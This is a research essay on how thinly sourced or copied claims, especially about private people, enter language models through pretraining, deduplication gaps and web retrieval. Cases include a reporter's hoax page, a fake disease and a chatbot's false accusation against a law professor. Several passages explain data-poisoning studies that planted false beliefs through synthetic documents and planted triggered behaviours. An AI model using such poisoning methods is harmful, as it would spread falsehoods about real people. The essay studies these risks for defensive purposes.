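Copy detection works best when sources overlap on many questions, though five can be enough. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which ten sources list the capitals of five American states, and the model gives one pair of sources a 0.004% chance of being independent and another pair 79%. But a claim about a private person may be the only thing two websites have in common, and there may be no competing claim. If a handful of sites say that the harbour pilot Marrowby ran a ferry aground, no other site is likely to say that Marrowby didn't, so the story wins a vote among the sources.

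The basic method misses paraphrases because it compares entries in a table and treats any two that don't match exactly as different. An extension handles similar spellings, but a person or program must first extract the factual claims from news stories. These claims often survive rewriting. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four language models write articles from a mixture of accurate and false accounts. In runs where the models' own earlier articles replaced part of the outside material, 92 of the 96 final articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other runs, although fewer endorsed it. Liu suggests that search systems record which articles derive from the same account and weight them accordingly.

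*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that copying from a good source is hard to detect because the copier shares few mistakes with it. This matters for claims about people, since a newspaper that is right about nearly everything can still print one false detail. Dong and colleagues simulated something similar by adding a group of falsifiers to 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied everything from one another did not overturn any true answers, but four were enough to do so when they were accurate about everything else and didn't copy every entry.

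Sources can also make the same mistake without copying. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and Dong, 2015) gives the example of programs that use the same rules to extract facts from web pages. Two reporters may attend the same misleading briefing, or two directories may list a job that someone has since left. These errors aren't independent in the sense that Bayes' rule requires, but a search for copying could miss the reporters' shared error and lead to the false conclusion that one directory copied the other.

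Language models can read paraphrases, so they are promising tools for judging whether sources are independent. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, the search assistant of the Chinese company Tencent, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), the several pages cited in support all traced back to one source. Counting different websites would have missed this, because nearly every answer passes that test. The data are mainly Chinese and come from one service, so the share may be quite different elsewhere.

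The researchers also trained a small model to grade how answers use their sources, including whether the sources are independent. Its overall grade matched the reference grade in 84% of 1,160 test cases, up from 38% before training. But such a model has only the pages that the search fetched. If the search didn't fetch the local newspaper's original article about the councillor, and two rewrites of it don't mention the newspaper, the model may well count the rewrites as two independent sources.

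## How a thinly sourced claim is learned in training

Each copy of a claim in the pretraining data gives the model more text to predict and makes the claim a little easier for the model to reproduce. Pretraining doesn't involve counting sources, so this happens whether the copy comes from a new witness or from the same newspaper story as the last fifty copies.

### From a sentence to the weights

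Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Marrowby ran a ferry aground in 2009". Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A rare surname might become three tokens ("Mar", "row" and "by"), while "ferry" would probably be one. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it.

After "Marrowby ran a ferry", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A partly trained model might give "aground", the token that does come next in the training text, a probability of 2%. The training program measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so 2% means an error of 3.9 and 50% would mean 0.7. The program calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's parameters, or weights, would affect the error, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. The next time those words appear,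 the model will probably give "aground" a slightly higher probability.

Training on one sentence changes the model's weights very little, and later text can reverse the change. But 200 versions of the story all strengthen the same association between the name and the accident, whether the story is a rumour or a court finding. The text usually has no label naming its publisher, although developers can add one.

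### More documents, better recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much repetition in the training data matters. For trivia questions such as where the poet Dante was born, they used software to find every training document that mentioned both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

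Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on those questions. The researchers also deleted all the matching documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of one dataset, and trained a smaller model on the rest. On questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full dataset. This suggests that the documents cause the better recall.

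The count is rough. When the researchers read 300 of the matching documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. They also counted documents rather than sources, which matters more for single-source claims because a thousand pages that copy one encyclopedia entry count as a thousand documents.

Newer work finds the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of the references. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, model size and the number of publications on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. But the number of publications on a topic is a weak measure of how often any one paper comes up. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses citation counts, which are a closer measure. Across 100 papers,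 the more-cited half scored about 72% higher for factual accuracy than the less-cited half.

*LMEnt* (2025) suggests that when a fact appears in training matters, as well as how often. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose with both the frequency of the particular name used in the question and the frequency of the person or thing it referred to. A claim that many pages make about "Captain Marrowby" might therefore come up less readily when someone asks about Ilse Marrowby.

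A model may also store a claim without producing it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the original page up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first. With reasoning, the failure rate fell to 11 or 12%.

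Obscure and popular subjects differed mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63% from the least-viewed pages and 85% from the most-viewed. So if a chatbot doesn't mention the ferry when someone asks about Marrowby, the claim may still be in the weights, and the chatbot could recall it if asked differently or given longer to reason. However, even an obscure Wikipedia page is copied across the web, so these results don't measure how well models store a sentence from a single forum post.

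### How many exposures storage takes

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used fictional biographies to control exactly how often each fact was repeated in training. They generated datasets of up to 20 million biographies, each giving details such as a birth date, university and employer, and trained models from scratch on these alone. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

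One of these biographies contains roughly 50 bits, including 16 for the birth date. A small model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the biographies of about four million people after 1,000 exposures to each, and about half as many after 100. These figures measure a model's total capacity, so they don't mean that it needs 100 or 1,000 copies to learn one claim.

Repetition matters more when most of the training text is about something else, as it is on the web. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the text useless for learning the biographies, models stored only a twentieth as much from 100 exposures as they had without the useless text. Increasing the exposures to 300 brought storage to only a third of that earlier level, and 1,000 brought it to about three-quarters. Beginning each useful passage with a marker reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, which is one reason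 for interest in source labels.

The wording can change from one exposure to the next. In the main experiments, the program chose new sentence patterns and a new order each time, so a model almost never saw the same biography text twice. A model could learn a claim in the same way from 200 rewrites of it in the training text.

### What removing duplicates leaves behind

Developers remove duplicate pages from training text to save computing time and improve the model. This process mostly compares wording rather than claims, so the ferry story can count more than once. The pipeline described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, removes exact copies, uses a fast method called MinHash to find pairs of pages that are probably similar, and then usually checks how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one page into the other.

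MinHash treats a page as a set of short overlapping strings. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of strings they share divided by the number of different strings in the two together. Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so the program reduces each page to a short list of numbers, chosen so that the chance of two pages having the same number in a given position equals s. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), the strings are five characters long and each page gets 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. The program examines a pair only if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which has a probability of

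1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 92% for pages with a similarity of 0.8, 5% at 0.5 and less than 0.1% at 0.3. The program then groups pages with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 and keeps one from each group.

A news story that retells the ferry claim in new words will easily fall below 0.8 similarity, so it stays in the training data. So does a long profile of Marrowby that copies the ferry sentence word for word, because the rest of the page is different. Some developers also remove repeated passages within pages, but *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) notes that many such methods look for exact matches of at least 50 tokens, and a single sentence about a ferry is usually shorter than that.

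Comparing meaning instead of wording can catch rewrites. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a set of claims for training a fact-checking model. MinHash removed near-copies from the set but not paraphrases, so the researchers added a second pass that compared meaning. Doing this across the web might reduce 200 retellings to one. But it could also merge the accounts of two reporters who each saw the accident, because their accounts would mean the same thing and neither method measures whether they are independent.

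Copies of a page can influence training even after they are removed. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual training dataset, keeps one page from each group of near-copies but records the group's size. Its developers used those counts to decide how often to repeat pages in training.

Copies of a passage reinforce one another in training even when their wording differs slightly. Shilov and colleagues inserted ten copies of each 100-token passage into books and trained a small model on the books. They scored how well the model's predictions separated these passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, and ten copies with four tokens changed scored 0.87. With 32 tokens changed, the score was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry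 safeguards* (2026) reports that, in a later version of the research, copies with a tenth of their text altered kept 60 to 80% of the effect of exact ones. Because these tests measure memory for wording, Allen-Zhu and Li's reworded biographies are better evidence of how models learn facts.

Removing duplicates from training data seems to help least with the most-copied text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that, among passages that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates cut the share a model could reproduce from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for passages that appeared more than about 100 times, perhaps because the process always misses some near-copies.

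### "Seen once" is not "single-source"

Models tend to make up answers about arbitrary facts that appear only once in their training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, OpenAI expects a model that has just finished pretraining to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning starts by estimating how much a model hasn't seen. If a birthday statement is removed at random from the training text and that birthday appeared only once, the remaining text doesn't contain it. The share of birthdays that appear only once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next birthday will be one that wasn't in the training text. When a person's birthday is missing, no pattern in the text separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

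To turn this into a limit on accuracy, OpenAI's researchers imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, according to whether it gives them more than a certain probability. Half of the test statements are true and half are false. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the model can't recognise the correct birthday for 20% of people. It then misclassifies 20% of the true statements, which are 10% of the whole test, and doubling that gives 20%. For birthdays, V/E is well below 1%, and δ is normally small after pretraining.

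*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* adds that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to make a model hallucinate about facts that tend to appear more than once. A well-repeated claim can still be wrong, though. "Seen once" refers to appearances in the training text, while "single-source" refers to where a claim came from. The ferry story has one root source, a forum user. If 200 pages copy it, it appears at least 200 times in the training text, and the model will probably repeat it as the forum user told it, including any errors. OpenAI's proof leaves out such errors because it assumes that all the training text is true.

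Three invented claims about Marrowby show how far apart repetition and evidence can be:

| Claim | Pages in training text | Root sources | Likely answer from memory | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where Marrowby trained, according to one staff directory | 1 | 1 | Often invented | As good as the directory |
| Ran a ferry aground, according to a much-copied forum post | 200 | 1 | The story as told | One anonymous post |
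| Rescued a swimmer, according to two witnesses who reported it separately | 2 | 2 | Unreliable | Two independent accounts |

The model is most likely to repeat the claim with the weakest evidence. Training models to decline when uncertain should reduce wrong answers about the college, but it would do little about the ferry story, because the model gives that story a high probability.

### Planting a false fact on purpose

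Training a large model from scratch to test the effect of one false claim would be very expensive, so researchers usually give a finished model extra training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated a false fact as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 false facts, which ranged from a plausible statement about a golfer's career to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law.

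They then measured how deeply the model held each belief. Here, believing a fact means using it in other tasks, sticking to it when challenged and representing it internally much as the model represents true statements.

By these standards, most of the beliefs were deep. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing recipes. Telling models that their recent training had included something false, and that they should answer from common sense, made little difference. Most of the beliefs also survived a four-turn argument with another model that pointed out the contradictions. Longer reasoning didn't help either. In a test on a second model, Qwen3-32B, answers switched between the true and false claims partway through the reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

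The researchers also trained simple statistical detectors on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. These detectors classified most of the planted facts as true. Stricter detectors, designed to pick out planted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The absurd facts were much weaker on nearly every test.

False claims about private people are more like the plausible facts than the absurd ones. A harbour pilot running a ferry aground doesn't conflict with physics or common sense, and hardly any other text about Marrowby exists to contradict the claim.

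The apparent quality of the source made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to refer to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to none, and the model absorbed the false facts about equally well each time. They cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable, so the question remains open. But their result gives no reason to expect a model to discount a claim because it comes from an anonymous forum.

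The planted beliefs typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The number of web pages needed to teach a model a false claim in pretraining could be different. The false documents made up half of the extra training, a far higher share than any one claim has of the web, and they often had to override something the model had already learned. A claim about an obscure person is surrounded by much more unrelated text but has much less to override, and we can't tell from the experiment how these differences balance out.

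In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small number of documents could change a model's behaviour, and that the number stayed roughly constant as models got bigger. The change they tested was an odd response to a cue that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so the rest of the training did little to counteract that response. A false belief about a person has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, and it competes with everything else the model has learned about that person and similar people. The finding therefore doesn't show that the same number of pages would make a model believe something false.

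### Warnings in the text

Labelling a claim as false may not stop a model from learning it. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Making the notice more conspicuous did not help.

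The model could understand the notices, since it easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But pretraining-style training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not it is true. The text below the notice repeatedly states the false fact, and learning the fact makes that text easier to predict. This is probably why the notices had so little effect, though the experiment doesn't prove it.

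The researchers did prevent the belief when they began the training conversations with an instruction to pretend that a false account was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that it had learned the account as part of a role, separate from its normal way of answering. A similar instruction in documents was only partly effective.

The test documents argued for a false fact at length beneath a short notice. A fact-check argues against the claim throughout, so a model may learn something quite different from it, and this result does not show that fact-checks spread the claims they debunk. The test documents are more like an article that describes an accusation in detail and adds one line saying it is unproven, or a Wikipedia page with a warning banner, such as the page that falsely named Joe Streater. If even an explicit statement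 that a text is false has so little effect, a banner about missing sources would probably not have stopped a model from learning the sentences below it.

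## How a single web page becomes a chatbot's answer

A chatbot that can search the web can repeat a claim that was not in its model's training data. The claim may be a few hours old and appear on only one page.

### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Ilse Marrowby is a safe harbour pilot, and the forum post about the ferry is the only page that bears on the question. Systems differ in detail, but most go through roughly these steps:

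1. A language model turns the question into search queries, such as "Ilse Marrowby harbour pilot accident". The word "accident" wasn't in the question, and it favours pages that report one.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, mostly cite pages that already rank well, according to Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an analysis by the search marketing company Ahrefs.
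3. Software splits the pages into passages and picks the ones closest in meaning to the question. A common method turns the question and each passage into long lists of numbers and compares their directions. The score, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions match exactly.
4. The system pastes the chosen passages into the model's input next to the question. Business systems typically use 10 to 50 passages.
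5. The model writes an answer from what is now in front of it.

None of these steps checks how the forum user knew about the ferry. A ranked list always has a first result, even when every page on it is poor, and no other page competes with the post about Marrowby.

Step 3 can also separate a claim from its caveat. If the forum user describes the accident in one paragraph and admits three paragraphs later that they heard about it in a pub, the claim and the caveat may end up in different passages. The passage about the accident matches the question more closely, so the model may receive only that one. Even if it receives both, it may leave out the caveat to keep the answer short.

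If other sites have copied the post, step 4 can make the problem worse. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that working systems regularly give the model the same passage more than once. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building such systems, don't remove duplicates by default. The large chatbots may work differently, but a filter for exact duplicates would still miss reworded copies.

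Companies can quickly change which sites their chatbots draw on. Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, which collected the data, suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data collection. If the change is real, an answer that relied on a Reddit post in July could have lost that source by late August, even though nobody had edited the post.

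### The hot dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a false article for his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked "the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" and put Germain first, with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. The others on the list were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

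Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, as was ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Germain's account, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while they seemed to treat it as more credible. The addition should have made almost no difference, because a hoaxer can type those words as easily as an honest writer.

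The page almost certainly reached the answers through search, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because developers take months to train and release a model. Its arrival through search also made the problem easier to fix.

The test shows that one page on an obscure site can be enough to supply a chatbot's answer. It doesn't show how often such a page works, because Germain chose a subject nobody else had written about and asked a question that only his page answered. Claude's result is ambiguous. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* says that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick the page up. Claude may also have answered without searching, in which case the result doesn't show that it would reject a false page it had read.

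Attempts to repeat the trick had mixed results. Germain published a second page about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for them during the interview, AI Overviews described two of the officers as real. But when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot dog ranking with herself on top, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was because other pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was false.

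Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo tried similar questions after the story broke, Google's summary said that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters. When pressed for real data, it traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page. That is an excellent answer, but ChatGPT could draw on a well-publicised confession, which is unlikely to exist for a false page about a harbour pilot.

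Pages as thin as Germain's already exist about real people who haven't consented. CJR's *When the Pink-Slime Researchers Become the Pink Slime* (2025) describes several websites that invented quotations about Elon Musk's new encyclopedia and attributed them to Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University. The magazine doesn't report that a chatbot repeated the quotations. It has no reason to think that the sites attract many readers, but Germain's site didn't have many either.

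### A denial cited as evidence

A page can also supply a false claim by denying it. In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT for examples of sexual harassment by law professors, with quotations from newspapers. One example was a false accusation against Jonathan Turley of George Washington University, with a quotation from a Washington Post article that doesn't exist. ChatGPT had invented the accusation, so it can't be traced to a source. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* reports that nobody had ever accused Turley of harassing a student.

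Turley then described what had happened in a USA Today column, which is reproduced in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023). Later that week, reporters at The Washington Post put Volokh's question to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. ChatGPT no longer named Turley, but Bing did and repeated the false accusation. According to Will Oremus, one of the reporters, Bing cited Turley's own column and several pages that had picked it up.

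Turley had to describe the accusation to deny it, so his column contained his name and most of the words in the question. That is probably why the system retrieved it. If nobody had made the accusation before, few other pages would have matched as well. The system found the right page, but the model's answer left out that Turley was calling the claim false. Anyone counting Bing's links would have found several publications, but all of them traced back to Turley's denial.

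In a reply quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Washington Post on ChatGPT Making Up Defamatory Accusations*, Microsoft listed content filtering and monitoring among its safeguards and pointed out that users are told they are dealing with an AI system. None of these measures would help a reader who trusted an answer because the list of sources included familiar names, without reading the sources themselves.

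Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. ChatGPT did much better with the hot dog story in 2026, when it used follow-up coverage to call the claim false. But these are single cases on different subjects, so they can't show how often a current system still mistakes a denial of a claim for a report that it is true.

### From fake paper to real paper

Turley's case ended with a chatbot's answer. The invented skin condition bixonimania went on into a medical journal.

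The first of Almira Osmanovic Thunström's two fake papers, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on a preprint server on 26 April 2024, after her team's blog posts. It claimed that the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 6 May under the names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. "Izgubljenovic" roughly means "lying loser". One paper stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

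According to Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot was already calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April. The first paper was then at most four days old and the second hadn't appeared, so Copilot may have drawn only on the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström explains the experiment mainly through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use to train models, but a live web search seems a more likely source for such early answers.

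In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes asking chatbots about red eyelids and first getting sensible suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Each detail narrowed the question, until the pages her team had written were among the few that fitted. Questions about people can narrow in the same way. Many pages may mention where a councillor works, but perhaps only one gives the reason the councillor left an earlier job.

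In November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. One sentence in the discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and says research into the mechanism is under way. It has a numbered reference like any other sentence in that section. The study repeats none of the jokes, so its readers had no sign that anything was wrong.

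The sentence stood for 16 months. The journal's *Retraction* (2026), dated 30 March, identifies three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the researchers disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the second fake paper on 10 April.

Osmanovic Thunström says that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made language models treat the condition as more real. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing answers from before and after November 2024. The cycle also depended on people, since researchers had to cite the fake work and reviewers had to let the citation through.

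### An encyclopedia written by AI

Emily Bell was falsely quoted about Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. AI systems write all of its articles. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* explains that readers can request changes but can't edit the text.

In early 2026 The Guardian put just over a dozen questions to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports that the citations appeared in answers on obscure subjects, such as who owns certain Iranian foundations, but not on heavily covered ones, such as the attack on the US Capitol. ChatGPT also cited Grokipedia when it repeated discredited claims about Sir Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against the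 Holocaust denier David Irving. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters.

Grokipedia is usually cited far less often than the nine times in a dozen or so questions that The Guardian found. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations raising accuracy concerns* reports that the marketing firm Profound put Grokipedia's share at one or two in every 10,000 ChatGPT citations. In March, Law counted about 356,000 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. These figures are compatible with The Guardian's because a source that is negligible across all questions can still matter a great deal on subjects that few others cover, which include most living people.

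Citation counts may also miss some of Grokipedia's influence. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* says that ChatGPT reportedly used material from the encyclopedia without listing it as a source. This seems to conflict with an account of nine explicit citations, unless the cited and uncited uses occurred in different answers.

When a chatbot cites Grokipedia and Wikipedia together, the two may not be independent sources. Law compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and found an average cosine similarity of 0.79, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. This doesn't prove copying, since two accurate articles about the same person would also be similar. But language models learn from Wikipedia, so an error there could easily end up in an encyclopedia that a language model writes.

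Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results began to fall sharply in early 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes an analyst who saw the same decline in ChatGPT and in Google's AI answers. Google's search rankings may therefore influence what a rival company's chatbot cites.

### What sways a model when pages disagree

Retrieval sometimes returns pages that contradict one another. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues tested which pages models' answers then follow by altering documents and checking whether the answers changed. Many of the stylistic changes, which they based on what influences human readers, had no effect or made a document less persuasive. Changes that made the text more relevant to the question, while barely altering its style, made it much more persuasive.

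This helps explain the earlier cases. Germain's title was almost word for word the question people later asked, and Turley's column closely matched a question about accusations against law professors. A blog post headed "Was Marrowby to blame for the ferry accident?" looks more like an answer to that question than a court record clearing Marrowby does, even though the court record may be much better evidence.

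Later research finds that the name on a document does have some influence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) lists institutional labels and source authority among the things known to shift a model's answer. This needn't contradict the 2024 result. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) contrasts newspapers, governments and social media using conflicting facts that are equally plausible, so the model has little besides the type of source to choose by. On the open web, differences in relevance could outweigh the type of source.

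Repetition also sways models. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which repeating one source word for word moved models as much as real agreement between several sources, probably because the models responded to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it. In another test, called GroupQA, paraphrases of a single argument could outweigh separate arguments for the other side. The order of the documents also affected the answers. The models' explanations didn't always reflect what had influenced them, so asking a chatbot why it believed a claim may not reveal the effect of repetition.

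Extra copies of a document seem to make answers only slightly more accurate. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* describes research in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved correctness, while a more diverse set of documents improved it a lot.

A developer can tell the model to be careful. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a test in which models write a report about a named subject from a set of documents. One version of the instructions only asks for the report, and another asks the model to hedge and acknowledge any conflicts. Such an instruction can help only if the documents disagree, and if the forum post is the only source on Marrowby and the ferry, the model has no conflict to report.

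### Do any models discount copies?

Some models can tell that several pages repeat a single source, at least when the copying is visible. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other models mostly did so in the tests with invented subjects such as Veramoor, where every page cited its source. A model has much less to go on when a news site rewrites a forum post without mentioning it.

Another approach is to sort the evidence before the model writes anything. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* tests this by labeling each record to show which records depend on the same source. The researchers split records into separate groups or merged them into one, keeping the content and the number of input slots the same. The change in grouping alone changed how much weight the evidence carried. A system could therefore count ten copies of the ferry story as one report, provided that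 an earlier step had identified them as copies. The researchers supplied the labels in the experiment, but ordinary web pages don't come with them.

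## Recording where a model's claims come from

Web pages don't come with labels showing which of them share a source, so somebody has to record where claims come from. A developer can add labels to the training text, search the training text for the origin of a finished answer, or keep records in the index that a chatbot searches.

### Web addresses in the training text

The easiest label to add is a page's web address, which most collections of training text already include. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model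 trained without domain names averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

The label also gives users a way to steer the model. It got 60.9% right on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site was placed before the questions, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses helped too, so a label can improve the answers without naming a good source. After further tests, some with scrambled addresses, the researchers concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. Grouping pages this way doesn't bring together the copies of a laundered claim, because they sit on many different sites.

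Later work found limits to the method. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only detailed labels sped up training, and combining two helpful kinds brought no lasting gain. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels can make a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage.

Labels can also help a model learn more from text that is rich in facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment where useless text crowded out biographies, the model learned which label to favour from the text alone. But it favoured the biographies because training repeated their facts, and it would favour a site full of widely copied rumours for the same reason.

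### Can a label teach a model which sources are right?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested tags that tracked accuracy. They gave random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, to most of a set of 4,000 famous people. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. The reliable tag appeared only on statements that fitted the questions and answers, and the unreliable tag only on those that didn't.

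Next, they trained the model on statements about new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. The model later answered questions about an alias better if the statement about it had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters.

This may explain why Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent quality of a source made little difference when they planted false facts. Nothing in their extra training showed which sources had been right before.

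Two further results make the method less attractive for claims about people. When the researchers made each tag accurate only 95% of the time, the model absorbed false statements with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. In the same way, a model could absorb a respected newspaper's one mistake about a councillor because the paper is usually right. In the main version of the experiment, the researchers also couldn't tell from the model's internal activity while it answered which tag a statement had carried, even though the tag had affected what the model learned.

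### Training a model to name its documents

A more ambitious approach trains the model to produce the label along with the answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 documents containing facts about invented people. They gave each document an identifier made from parts of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents, with the identifier after every sentence. Then they used questions about half of the documents to teach it to follow each answer with an identifier.

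The model correctly answered 88.8% of the questions about the other half. Its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. That is far better than guessing among 100,000 documents, but the first choice was still wrong more than half the time.

Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Putting it only at the beginning or end of a document added less text but worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to single facts. An identifier at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it, but this makes every answer slower. The method also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order.

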